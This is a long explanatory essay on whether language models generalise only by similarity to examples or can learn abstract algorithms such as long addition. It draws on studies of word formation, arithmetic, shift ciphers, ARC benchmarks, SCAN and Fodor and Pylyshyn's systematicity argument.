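# Whether language models that generalise by similarity can learn abstract algorithms

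## What the question asks and what is needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which can translate, write software and do research mathematics. In 2026, one of these models found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for almost 90 years. Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* begins with this discovery.

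Researchers nonetheless disagree about what happens inside a model when it gets even a simple sum right. It may follow a general procedure, as a pocket calculator does. Or it may answer each new question by its resemblance to questions in its training text, and have seen enough text for this to work often. Success on hard problems has not resolved the disagreement. In July 2026, two months after a model from OpenAI had solved another famous open problem, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still called the science "far from settled". Arithmetic is a good test case because anyone can state the correct procedure exactly and check every answer.

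### The argument in dispute

The sceptical case has a compact form, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave in *Math is hard* in October 2023. Marcus was looking at MathGLM, a model whose developers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, where ChatGPT managed about 5 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the system was "generalizing by similarity", doing better on cases in or near its training set, and that it never arrived at the kind of algorithm that a factory builds into a calculator. In steps:

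1. Language models generalise by similarity: they treat a new input as the training examples most like it were treated.
2. An algorithm applies to every input in its range, however little that input resembles earlier ones.
3. So language models have no abstract algorithms.

In this dispute, an algorithm is a finite set of instructions that gives the right answer for every input in a defined range. An article in Communications of the ACM states step 2 in terms of addition, whose logic "works for all m and for all n". Step 1 is a claim about the training distribution, meaning the kinds of examples a model learned from and how often each occurred. If step 1 is true, a model should do well on inputs close to that distribution and badly on inputs far from it.

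Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if we assume that a system that generalises by similarity cannot contain, or amount to, a procedure that ignores similarity. People seem to do both, since most adults know 25 + 25 by heart and can calculate 478 + 356.

Researchers hold four views on these steps. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) accept step 1 on evidence from English word formation and agree with step 2 that a rule would ignore how familiar a word is, but they draw the conclusion only for that task. Marcus accepts both steps and the general conclusion, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who made a related argument against neural networks in 1988. Other researchers deny step 1 as a general claim because they have found procedures inside networks, and *Against LLM Reductionism* cites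 small networks that learned fully general algorithms for addition. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, can accept both steps and still reject the inference to step 3, because they hold that a network with no explicit symbols can approximate a symbolic system extremely well.

Marcus (2026) has since granted, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI's model builds and manipulates symbolic models of the puzzles it solves, "to some unknown extent", and made the robustness of that ability the key question. His position has changed less than this may suggest, because the 2023 essay had already allowed that a hybrid of language model and symbolic machinery might work.

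### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Millière and Buckner (2026) give the standard account of how it runs in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Text enters as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or groups of digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer revises those vectors. In the transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, so the vector for "it" can come to include which noun "it" refers to. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given "To be or not to", it should give "be" the highest probability.

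Developers train a language model by adjusting its connection strengths, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

A system trained to predict words may still learn a procedure for doing something else. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that such a system merely predicts words, because this mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a complete description of what it does. Anything that makes 834 more probable after "478 + 356 =" lowers the training error, whether it is a memorised table or an algorithm.

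Language models can receive several digits as a single token. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. The model therefore receives 478 as one vector, with no separate digits to line up. GPT-5 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The group 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second.

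A single pass is one run of the network from input to next token. The network has a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama3-8B), which limits how many operations a pass can perform in sequence, however long the sum. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. This is called written working, a chain of thought or a scratchpad, and Millière and Buckner report that it lets models solve serial problems that no single pass can solve. The question of whether a language model can add may therefore have different answers for a single pass and for a model that uses written working.

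### Adding 478 and 356

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for long addition taught in school. Pupils write one number under the other with the ones digits aligned, add the columns from right to left, and carry a one into the next column whenever a column adds up to more than 9.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
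| Ones | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Adding 478 and 356 gives 834, but 478 and 356 don't appear anywhere in the instructions for addition. The method requires only knowing the hundred sums of two single digits and keeping track of one carry, whether the numbers have three digits or three hundred.

The procedure finds the leading digit last, but a language model ordinarily writes it first. Whether this answer begins with 7 or 8 depends on a carry from the tens, which could itself depend on a carry from the ones. In the worst case, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 445 + 554 is 999 but 446 + 554 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one input by one changes every digit of the output.

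There are other ways to reach 834. The simplest is to recall it, having met "478 + 356 = 834" before.

A second way is to guess from similar sums. Psychologists use the word "exemplar" for a single stored example that someone consults when judging a new case. Suppose the exemplars include 478 + 355 = 833 and 479 + 356 = 835. The new sum lies between them, and splitting the difference gives 834, which is correct. The method works here because sums that are close in size have answers that are close in size. If the nearest exemplar were 470 + 350 = 820, copying its answer would give only a number of about the right size. The result also depends on what counts as similar. 446 + 554 differs from 445 + 554 by only one digit, but the answers are 1000 and 999, so copying the digits of one answer to the other would get every digit wrong.

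A third way to add 478 and 356 is to combine heuristics, which are shortcuts that are right for some inputs but not guaranteed to be right for the rest. Since 478 is nearly 480 and 356 is about 355, the answer must be within a few integers of 835. Since 8 and 6 make 14, it must end in 4. Neither shortcut gives the answer alone, but only 834 fits both. This method never carries a digit from one column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues found units of this general kind in Llama3-8B, including one that responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.

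The last way is to run the algorithm. Its instructions are rules in the strict sense, meaning that each determines what to do from a symbolic description of the input alone. For example, "carry when a column's sum exceeds 9" applies to rare numbers as well as common ones.

These routes overlap. Recall is the extreme case of similarity, in which the nearest stored example is the question itself, and even the school method relies on recall for 8 + 6. But the routes would handle an unfamiliar case differently.

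A model can get short sums right without having learned an algorithm for addition. There are 900 three-digit numbers and so 810,000 ordered pairs of them, few enough for a table to hold every answer. A good enough set of exemplars or heuristics could also get them all right. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues point out that where a pattern in language is regular, accounts based on rules and accounts based on analogy predict the same behaviour, so rule-like behaviour is not evidence of a rule. For twenty-digit numbers, there are about 8 followed by 39 zeros ordered pairs, and no training text covers more than a tiny fraction of them. This is why researchers care about length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training.

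A model's wrong answers can be more informative about its method than its right ones. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compares multiplication across the sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The small models do clearly better on problems that appear in a text corpus, as one would expect from recall or similarity. In the larger models, more of the errors are off by exactly a multiple of ten, up to 100, as a person's might be after a slip in long multiplication. This evidence is indirect, since other methods could also produce such errors, but a count of correct answers would not have shown the difference. Researchers can also change a question in ways that should not matter to anyone who knows the rule. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) swap the order of the two numbers and change the symbols that stand for digits.

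Researchers can also look inside the network for a circuit, a part they can show carries out a particular computation. They test it with a causal intervention, changing some internal values and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "226 − 68 =", replaced the values in one component with those it had produced for "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first problem's answer towards the second's.

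### Terms from the older debate

Arguments about whether neural networks can follow rules are decades older than language models, and they supply much of the vocabulary.

Compositionality means building the meaning or result of a whole from its parts and how they combine. The numeral 478 is compositional because its value, 4 hundreds, 7 tens and 8 ones, depends on both its digits and their order.

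Systematicity means that anyone who can handle one combination of parts can also handle the related combinations. In Millière and Buckner's example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry".

Variable binding means assigning an item to a role, so that the same operation works whichever item fills it. In 7 − 4 the 7 fills the role "number to subtract from", and in 4 − 7 the 4 does. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why binding is a problem for a system made of vectors. If a network represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because order doesn't affect a sum. The network needs a way to mark which animal is chasing. Long addition also requires binding, because its instructions refer to "the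 digit in this column", which could be any digit.

Competence is what a system's knowledge would allow it to do, and performance is what it does given noise and limited memory and time. A clerk who knows long addition perfectly but slips in one column out of every hundred will get about 97 per cent of three-column sums right but only about 61 per cent of fifty-column sums, even though the clerk's knowledge is the same for both. Conversely, a pupil who has memorised the answer sheet performs well without knowing how to add.

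This matters for the argument from MathGLM, whose accuracy falls as numbers grow, a pattern Bie and colleagues also found in leading models of 2025. Generalising by similarity would produce that decline far from the training examples, but so would carrying out an algorithm carelessly. Marcus would not excuse a model's errors because a clerk makes them too. The standard in *Math is hard* is a representation of multiplication that is "complete, abstract, reliable", and the clerk is not reliable on fifty columns.

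## The view that language models generalise by similarity to examples

Hofmann and colleagues' study of English word formation (PNAS, May 2025) is the most direct evidence that a language model handles new cases by their resemblance to old ones. The study used a task on which following a rule and relying on similar examples would give different answers, and a model whose training data are public. Researchers need both to tell generalisation by similarity apart from a carelessly followed rule.

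### Two hundred invented adjectives

English turns adjectives into abstract nouns by adding -ity or -ness. Some adjective endings largely determine which suffix is used. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and adjectives in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness".

Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They tested GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion weights, on these adjectives. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could confirm that it contained neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them. They used 12 differently worded prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and recorded whether GPT-J gave the higher probability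 to the -ity noun or the -ness noun.

They then fitted two much simpler programs to the adjective–noun pairs in the Pile and checked which one predicted GPT-J's choices better.

The first program learns rules from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity". Each pair alone supports only a rule about one word. The program compares two pairs and keeps the sounds their adjectives share, which gives a broader rule, such as "after -tive, add -ity". Further comparisons give still broader rules. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words it gets right, reduced when few words match, so a rule that is right four times out of four can rank below one that is right 950 times out of 1,000. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits and makes no further use of the examples it learned from.

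The second program, the exemplar model, has no rules. It stores every adjective with its noun and compares a new adjective with all of them. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed the model in the 1980s to explain how people sort things into categories. In its usual form, the support for -ness, given a new adjective *x*, is

$$T_{\text{ness}}(x)=\sum_{j} n_j\, e^{-d(x,j)/s}$$

The sum runs over all stored adjectives *j* that form a noun in -ness. The distance *d(x, j)* measures how different *x* and *j* sound, *s* sets how quickly a stored word's influence falls with distance, and *n* is the weight of each stored word. The program computes the same sum for -ity and picks the suffix with the larger total. Because influence falls exponentially, one stored word at distance *s* counts for as much as about 55 at distance 5*s*, so a few close neighbours can outweigh a much larger number of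 distant words.

Both programs come in two versions. One counts each word once, however common it is. The other counts every occurrence in the training text, so a noun that appears 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of a noun that appears once. Linguists call this the difference between types and tokens. Here "token" means one occurrence of a word, not a piece of a language model's input.

The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version predicted, averaged over the prompts.

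| Ending | Different nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, by word | Rules, by occurrence | Exemplars, by word | Exemplars, by occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, all four versions make identical predictions for the regular endings. For -ive and -ous, the rule and exemplar models agree on only 54 per cent of the adjectives, and the exemplar model that counts occurrences comes closest to GPT-J by a modest margin. Its lead over the better rule learner is statistically significant for -ous but not for -ive, where it is less than three percentage points. It still mispredicts about three in ten of GPT-J's choices, compared with five in ten for random guessing.

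### Why GPT-J prefers "pepulativeness"

The accounts make different predictions for the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity", because their most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive.

The exemplar model predicts a new noun's suffix from the suffixes of similar words. The Pile contains 88 different nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness formed from adjectives in -lative. If all of them were equally similar to "pepulative" and each counted once, -ity would have 77 per cent of the support, and the version of the model that counts each word once does predict -ity. But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. When every occurrence counts, 98 per cent of the support from this neighbour goes to -ness. The version that counts occurrences therefore predicts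 "pepulativeness", the form to which GPT-J also gives the higher probability.

### The effect of word frequency

A defender of rules could reply that GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest, as some linguists say human speakers do. On their theory, a speaker stores only the exceptions and applies the regular rule afresh each time, so how often a regular form occurs should make no difference.

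Hofmann and colleagues tested this on real words. They first tested GPT-J on 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, with ten different endings. In 89.5 per cent of cases, it gave a higher probability to whichever of the two possible nouns was more frequent in its training text, so it had evidently retained a great deal about individual words. They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appeared in the Pile, and measured GPT-J's confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of that noun and the missing one. Confidence was higher for nouns with more than 100 occurrences than for nouns with ten or fewer. This held for all 12 prompts and all ten endings, including those like -less that almost always take -ness. They concluded that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

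That conclusion assumes that a system with a rule does not also store the words that rule could produce. The linguistic theories under test make this assumption, but it need not be true of a language model. Training pushes GPT-J to assign higher probability to words that appear often in its data, so its predictions would be more confident for frequent words even if it also had a rule for new ones.

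Another result fits analogy more specifically. Frequency mattered most for endings whose nouns split evenly between -ity and -ness, and the evenness of the split accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the frequency effect. An exemplar model predicts this, because when similar words are evenly split, only a word's own past occurrences can favour one form over the other. It also predicts the gradual slope the researchers found from irregular to regular endings, with no point where a separate mechanism seems to take over.

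### What the models fail to build

The study also compared the models with 22 native speakers, who chose between the two nouns for the invented adjectives. On the 100 adjectives ending in -ive and -ous, the exemplar model that counts each word once matched the speakers' majority choice 70 times. GPT-J matched it about 57 times and the more advanced GPT-4 only 42 times.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that this is because people generalise from the number of distinct words, whereas language models generalise from the number of occurrences. Their GPT-4 results support the claim about occurrences but give little support to exemplars over rules. On the same 100 adjectives, the exemplar model that counts occurrences agreed with GPT-4 on 65 and the corresponding rule learner on 62, while the versions that count distinct words each agreed with it on 54. The human comparison is also noisy. According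 to the preprint, agreement between people on these two endings was barely above chance, so the "majority choice" was often close to a tie.

People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise "pre-", "cancel" and "-ation". In a separate test of 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities.

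The senior author, Janet Pierrehumbert, concluded from these results that language models don't build a mental lexicon, a store with one entry per word that is separate from memories of the word's uses. She told Ravindran in *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* that the models therefore have no "metalevel word knowledge", and that this probably helps explain why they need so much training data. If she is right, this is a serious problem for arithmetic, because long addition treats a 7 as the same digit in a common number and a rare one, which requires an entry for 7 that doesn't depend on where it has occurred.

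The evidence for the missing lexicon is weaker than the evidence for frequency effects. A model trained to predict text should give a rare word a low probability even if its parts are transparent, so a low probability doesn't show that the model fails to recognise those parts. The researchers defend the comparison by citing a correlation between such probabilities and human reading times, but that correlation makes the probabilities only a rough proxy for familiarity.

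### How far the result reaches

GPT-J is an old model, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*. Its developers had not trained it to reason in writing, and the test required an immediate choice. The GPT-4 results extend the evidence only to 2023, and the researchers could not repeat the frequency tests on GPT-4 because its training text is secret.

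As the title of the Oxford announcement suggests, people also form these nouns by analogy, and many of them can do long addition. So forming words by analogy does not rule out having algorithms.

The task also has no exact rule to learn. Nobody can say that "pepulativity" is right and "pepulativeness" is wrong, and the Pile has no exceptionless rule for adjectives in -ive, so it is sensible to go by the nearest examples. Pierrehumbert told Ravindran that language models in general "do not use rules", but a study of nouns in -ity and -ness can't establish that for tasks where the data do follow a rule. The general claim needs evidence from tasks with exactly one right answer.

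### Matching pieces of earlier computations

Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues found evidence for this view in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, all of which can be solved by following exact procedures. GPT-4 correctly answered 59 per cent of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers, and 4 per cent of those multiplying two four-digit numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on a large set of multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included the written steps.

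To explain the pattern, Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from the values that go into it. Two different problems can share part of a graph. For example, 47 × 36 and 47 × 86 both contain 47 × 6 = 282. They checked how often the pieces of each test problem had appeared in the training data, and found that this was more often for problems the model got right. They concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces of computations they have seen, and combine the results without a general method.

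This is a more capable form of similarity than copying the nearest whole example, since a model could solve many new problems by recombining old pieces. It is also harder to distinguish from an algorithm. Long multiplication recombines the hundred products of single digits, and a pupil who knows 7 × 6 well will do better on problems that contain it. Failure on larger problems is stronger evidence for similarity, because those problems use the same smallest pieces and differ only in their number and arrangement. But part of the decline could come from accumulated slips, like the clerk's, and Dziri and colleagues themselves gave a mathematical argument that such errors compound.

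### Sensitivity to how probable the answer is

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that language models generalise by similarity. They reasoned that a system trained to predict probable text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it only requires shifting each letter back, whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which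 is no harder.

These results extend Hofmann and colleagues' finding about nouns to exact tasks. A rule in the strict sense applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar cases, but GPT-4's accuracy depended on familiarity. The results don't show that GPT-4 had no rule. It may have combined an unreliable version of the rule with a guess about likely sentences, much as a person decoding a smudged message letter by letter uses expectations about English to fill in doubtful letters, and so does worse on nonsense. Whether or not it had a rule, GPT-4 was less reliable than Marcus requires.

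The effect is smaller, but still present, in models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the cipher test in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first model of this type, its accuracy was 92 per cent on the most probable answers and 47 per cent on the least probable. o1 was nearly as accurate on improbable messages as GPT-4 had been on probable ones.

### Interpolating between stored programs

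François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed a version of the similarity view in which models can store procedures. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he described a language model as a database of small programs learned from its training text. A prompt works as a query that retrieves a program and runs it on the input. Because the programs are stored in a continuous space, the model can also interpolate, producing something between two stored programs, much as one can estimate 478 + 356 from slightly smaller and larger sums. On this account, a model may well contain something like an addition program, but it can't construct a program for a task far from anything it has stored.

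Chollet had published a test of that ability in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, recalling a familiar rule should help little. For years the results supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks that were new to it.

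Two harder versions followed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as people do on first exposure. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to only 7.78 per cent in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in a more favourable one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6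 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent in the more favourable set-up in December, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard one with 81.2 per cent.

The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes each game position to the model and carries information from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. The harness clearly matters, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model. But preserved reasoning contains only what the model has already worked out for itself, and the model still has to discover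 the rules of each game.

Some of these systems succeed by writing explicit rules, which is also relevant to the dispute. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking positions and planning moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that Frieder built on an open model. It scored 87 on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For the puzzles, the model writes programs that transform one grid into another and tests them. A program that passes these tests is a rule in the strict sense, because it depends only on a description of the grid. For the games, the model keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder did not train it on the test games.

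These scores refute the prediction that systems built on language models will fail at tasks whose rules are new to them. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's description of a single pass, because he had long argued that the way to solve ARC was to search for programs, and the systems of 2026 do search, by proposing a rule, testing it and revising it. Chollet and colleagues still maintained in January 2026 that reasoning models perform well only where their training has covered the relevant knowledge. That claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance which tasks the training doesn't cover. Otherwise any success can be explained as interpolation between programs that nobody knew the model had. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

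## The view that full generality needs variables and rules

Some systems solved the ARC tasks by writing explicit rules. An older tradition in cognitive science holds that only rules can make a system fully general. On this view, a procedure covers every case only if its rules apply to variables, such as "the digit in this column", rather than to particular items.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

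In the 1980s many researchers began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these models could not explain systematicity, the fact that speakers of a language who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book might know how to say only the first, because each line of the book can be learned separately.

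Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this. If both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, then anyone who has the parts and can arrange them has both thoughts.
3. A network either has structured symbols or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If it has them, it is a way of building a symbol system and not an alternative to one.

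The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind gave each thought its own node. Such a network could infer "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and Mary went, and from one saying that John and three friends went, yet fail when John went with two friends. The three inferences have the same logical form, but in the network each depends on a separate connection, and any of those could be missing. A designer could put them all in, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would only stipulate systematicity, without explaining why minds never have such gaps.

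Critics disputed both premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks. One such scheme, tensor product representations, combines a vector for each item with a vector for its role. Other critics replied that people are only imperfectly systematic.

*Systematicity redux*, a later article on the debate, describes the choice in step 4 as a dilemma for connectionism. The dilemma is for a theory of the human mind. The second option favours the view that a language model can learn to add, since a network that implements a symbol system could run the algorithm for addition. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that such networks were possible. To conclude that language models have no abstract algorithms, one must also show that training will not produce such a network.

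They also argued that a person's competence at addition covers an unlimited number of sums, and that pencil and paper improve only performance. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with a program and a separate memory tape, can likewise handle longer problems with more tape and the same program. But in a network, they argued, adding memory means adding units, which changes the connections and therefore the program. This objection has less force against a language model that writes out its working, since it can write more text without changing its weights.

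### A network that copies only even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) accepted that networks could represent general rules, but argued that the standard kinds could not learn them from a limited set of examples.

The argument depends on what he called the training space. Suppose every input is a list of features, each either 0 or 1. An input lies inside the training space if each of its features took the same value in some training example, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise.

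Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using ten input units, ten output units and a layer of ten hidden units between them. Trained on all 1,024 numbers, it copied every one correctly. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given an odd number, it copied every digit except the last, for which it always gave 0. Adding hidden units or layers, or changing the order of the examples, made no difference. People shown a five-digit version of the task concluded that the output repeats the input, and copied 11111 as 11111.

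The reason lies in how training changes the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, the change after each example is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t-o)\,o\,(1-o)\,a$$

Here *t* is the correct output, *o* is the network's output (between 0 and 1), *a* is the hidden unit's activity, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment.

For the last digit of an even number, *t* is always 0. If the output unit starts at *o* = 0.5 and the hidden unit has activity 0.8, the weight changes by *η* × (−0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.1*η*. Once training has reduced *o* to 0.1, the change is about −0.007*η*, which is smaller but still negative. No example increases the weight, so this output unit can only learn to stay off.

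The other nine output units learn to copy, but this has no effect on the weights into the tenth, because the formula contains no term for the other output units. A weight also changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is at 0 throughout training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. When the network is given an odd number, the final 1 passes through weights that training never adjusted, and the output unit that should respond has learned only to stay off.

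The network's answer is consistent with its training data, because "copy the input" and "copy nine digits and write 0" give the same output for every even number. The network learns the second function, although people prefer the first description.

People also bring more experience to the task, so Marcus tested whether experience would help the network. He first trained it to copy all 1,024 numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse numbers using only even examples. It still could not reverse odd numbers, whereas people who see that W X H becomes H X W can immediately turn S O C into C O S.

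The proof applies only to networks in which each connection learns separately. Marcus discussed a design it doesn't cover, in which a single copying unit moves along the number digit by digit. Because the same weights handle every position, what they learn from the first nine digits also works for the tenth. He replied that this network merely implements a symbolic program that copies each digit in turn.

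A transformer also uses the same weights at every position in a text. Griffiths and colleagues add that attention lets information at one position determine which other position the network reads from, much as a conventional computer looks up an address in memory. Every digit appears many times in a language model's training data. So we can't assume that the failure on odd numbers carries over to language models.

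### Learning to jump twice

Nearly 20 years later, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether newer networks had the same weakness. Their SCAN data set pairs each of 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation.

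In the first test, the networks trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, and the best one got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. One network still got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands, so it was not just memorising whole commands.

In the second test, the networks trained on every command that needed up to 22 actions and were then tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best accuracy was 20.8 per cent. The network that had done best overall scored 13.8 per cent, and it succeeded only on the commands most like those in its training. Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. When the researchers supplied the correct length, the best score rose to 60.2 per cent, but accuracy on the longest sequences was only 22.8 per cent.

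In the third test, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included other verbs in all their combinations. A person who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice", but Lake and Baroni wrote that the networks "fail spectacularly" at this. Unlike the last digit in Marcus's example, the action JUMP did occur in training, but only as the whole answer to a one-word command.

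Follow-up studies found that the result depended partly on the network. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks with attention generalised to some degree, and that simple networks could reach good accuracy on a new verb. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a version of the test in which the networks had seen all the words in other commands, and only an arrangement such as "jump around right" was new. Recurrent networks still failed to learn the rules. Convolutional networks, another common design, did better, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any rule either.

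### Training a network to pick up new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard transformer could pass tests of this kind if its training gave it practice at them. They divided training into many short episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, the network saw some study examples, which paired instructions with their correct outputs, and then had to carry out a new instruction. Since a word could mean something different in the next episode, the network could not rely on memorising its meaning and had to learn how to work out meanings from examples. This is why researchers call the method meta-learning, or learning to learn.

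Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people. Each person studied 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and then produced the circles for 10 new instructions. People gave the exact answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the study examples, people were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the network 77.8 per cent.

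The close match is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. When they took the network's most probable answers instead of sampling from its possible answers, its best version got every instruction right. A version of the method also brought errors below 1 per cent on SCAN's "jump" test and on similar tests with new words in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. These tests did not cover new sentence structures.

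During a test, the weights are fixed, and the network gets the meanings of the words from the study examples in its input. Marcus's proof doesn't cover this case, because it is about learning by changing weights. However, the network never has to produce a symbol that was absent from its training. The training episodes also vary which word goes with which meaning, so they already include the kind of novelty that the network meets in the test.

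Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the network had been trained on even more than that. If we ignore which word names which operation, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used combinations of rules that had already appeared in the 100,000 training episodes. The network could therefore have memorised patterns of operations and used the study examples only to work out which word named each operation.

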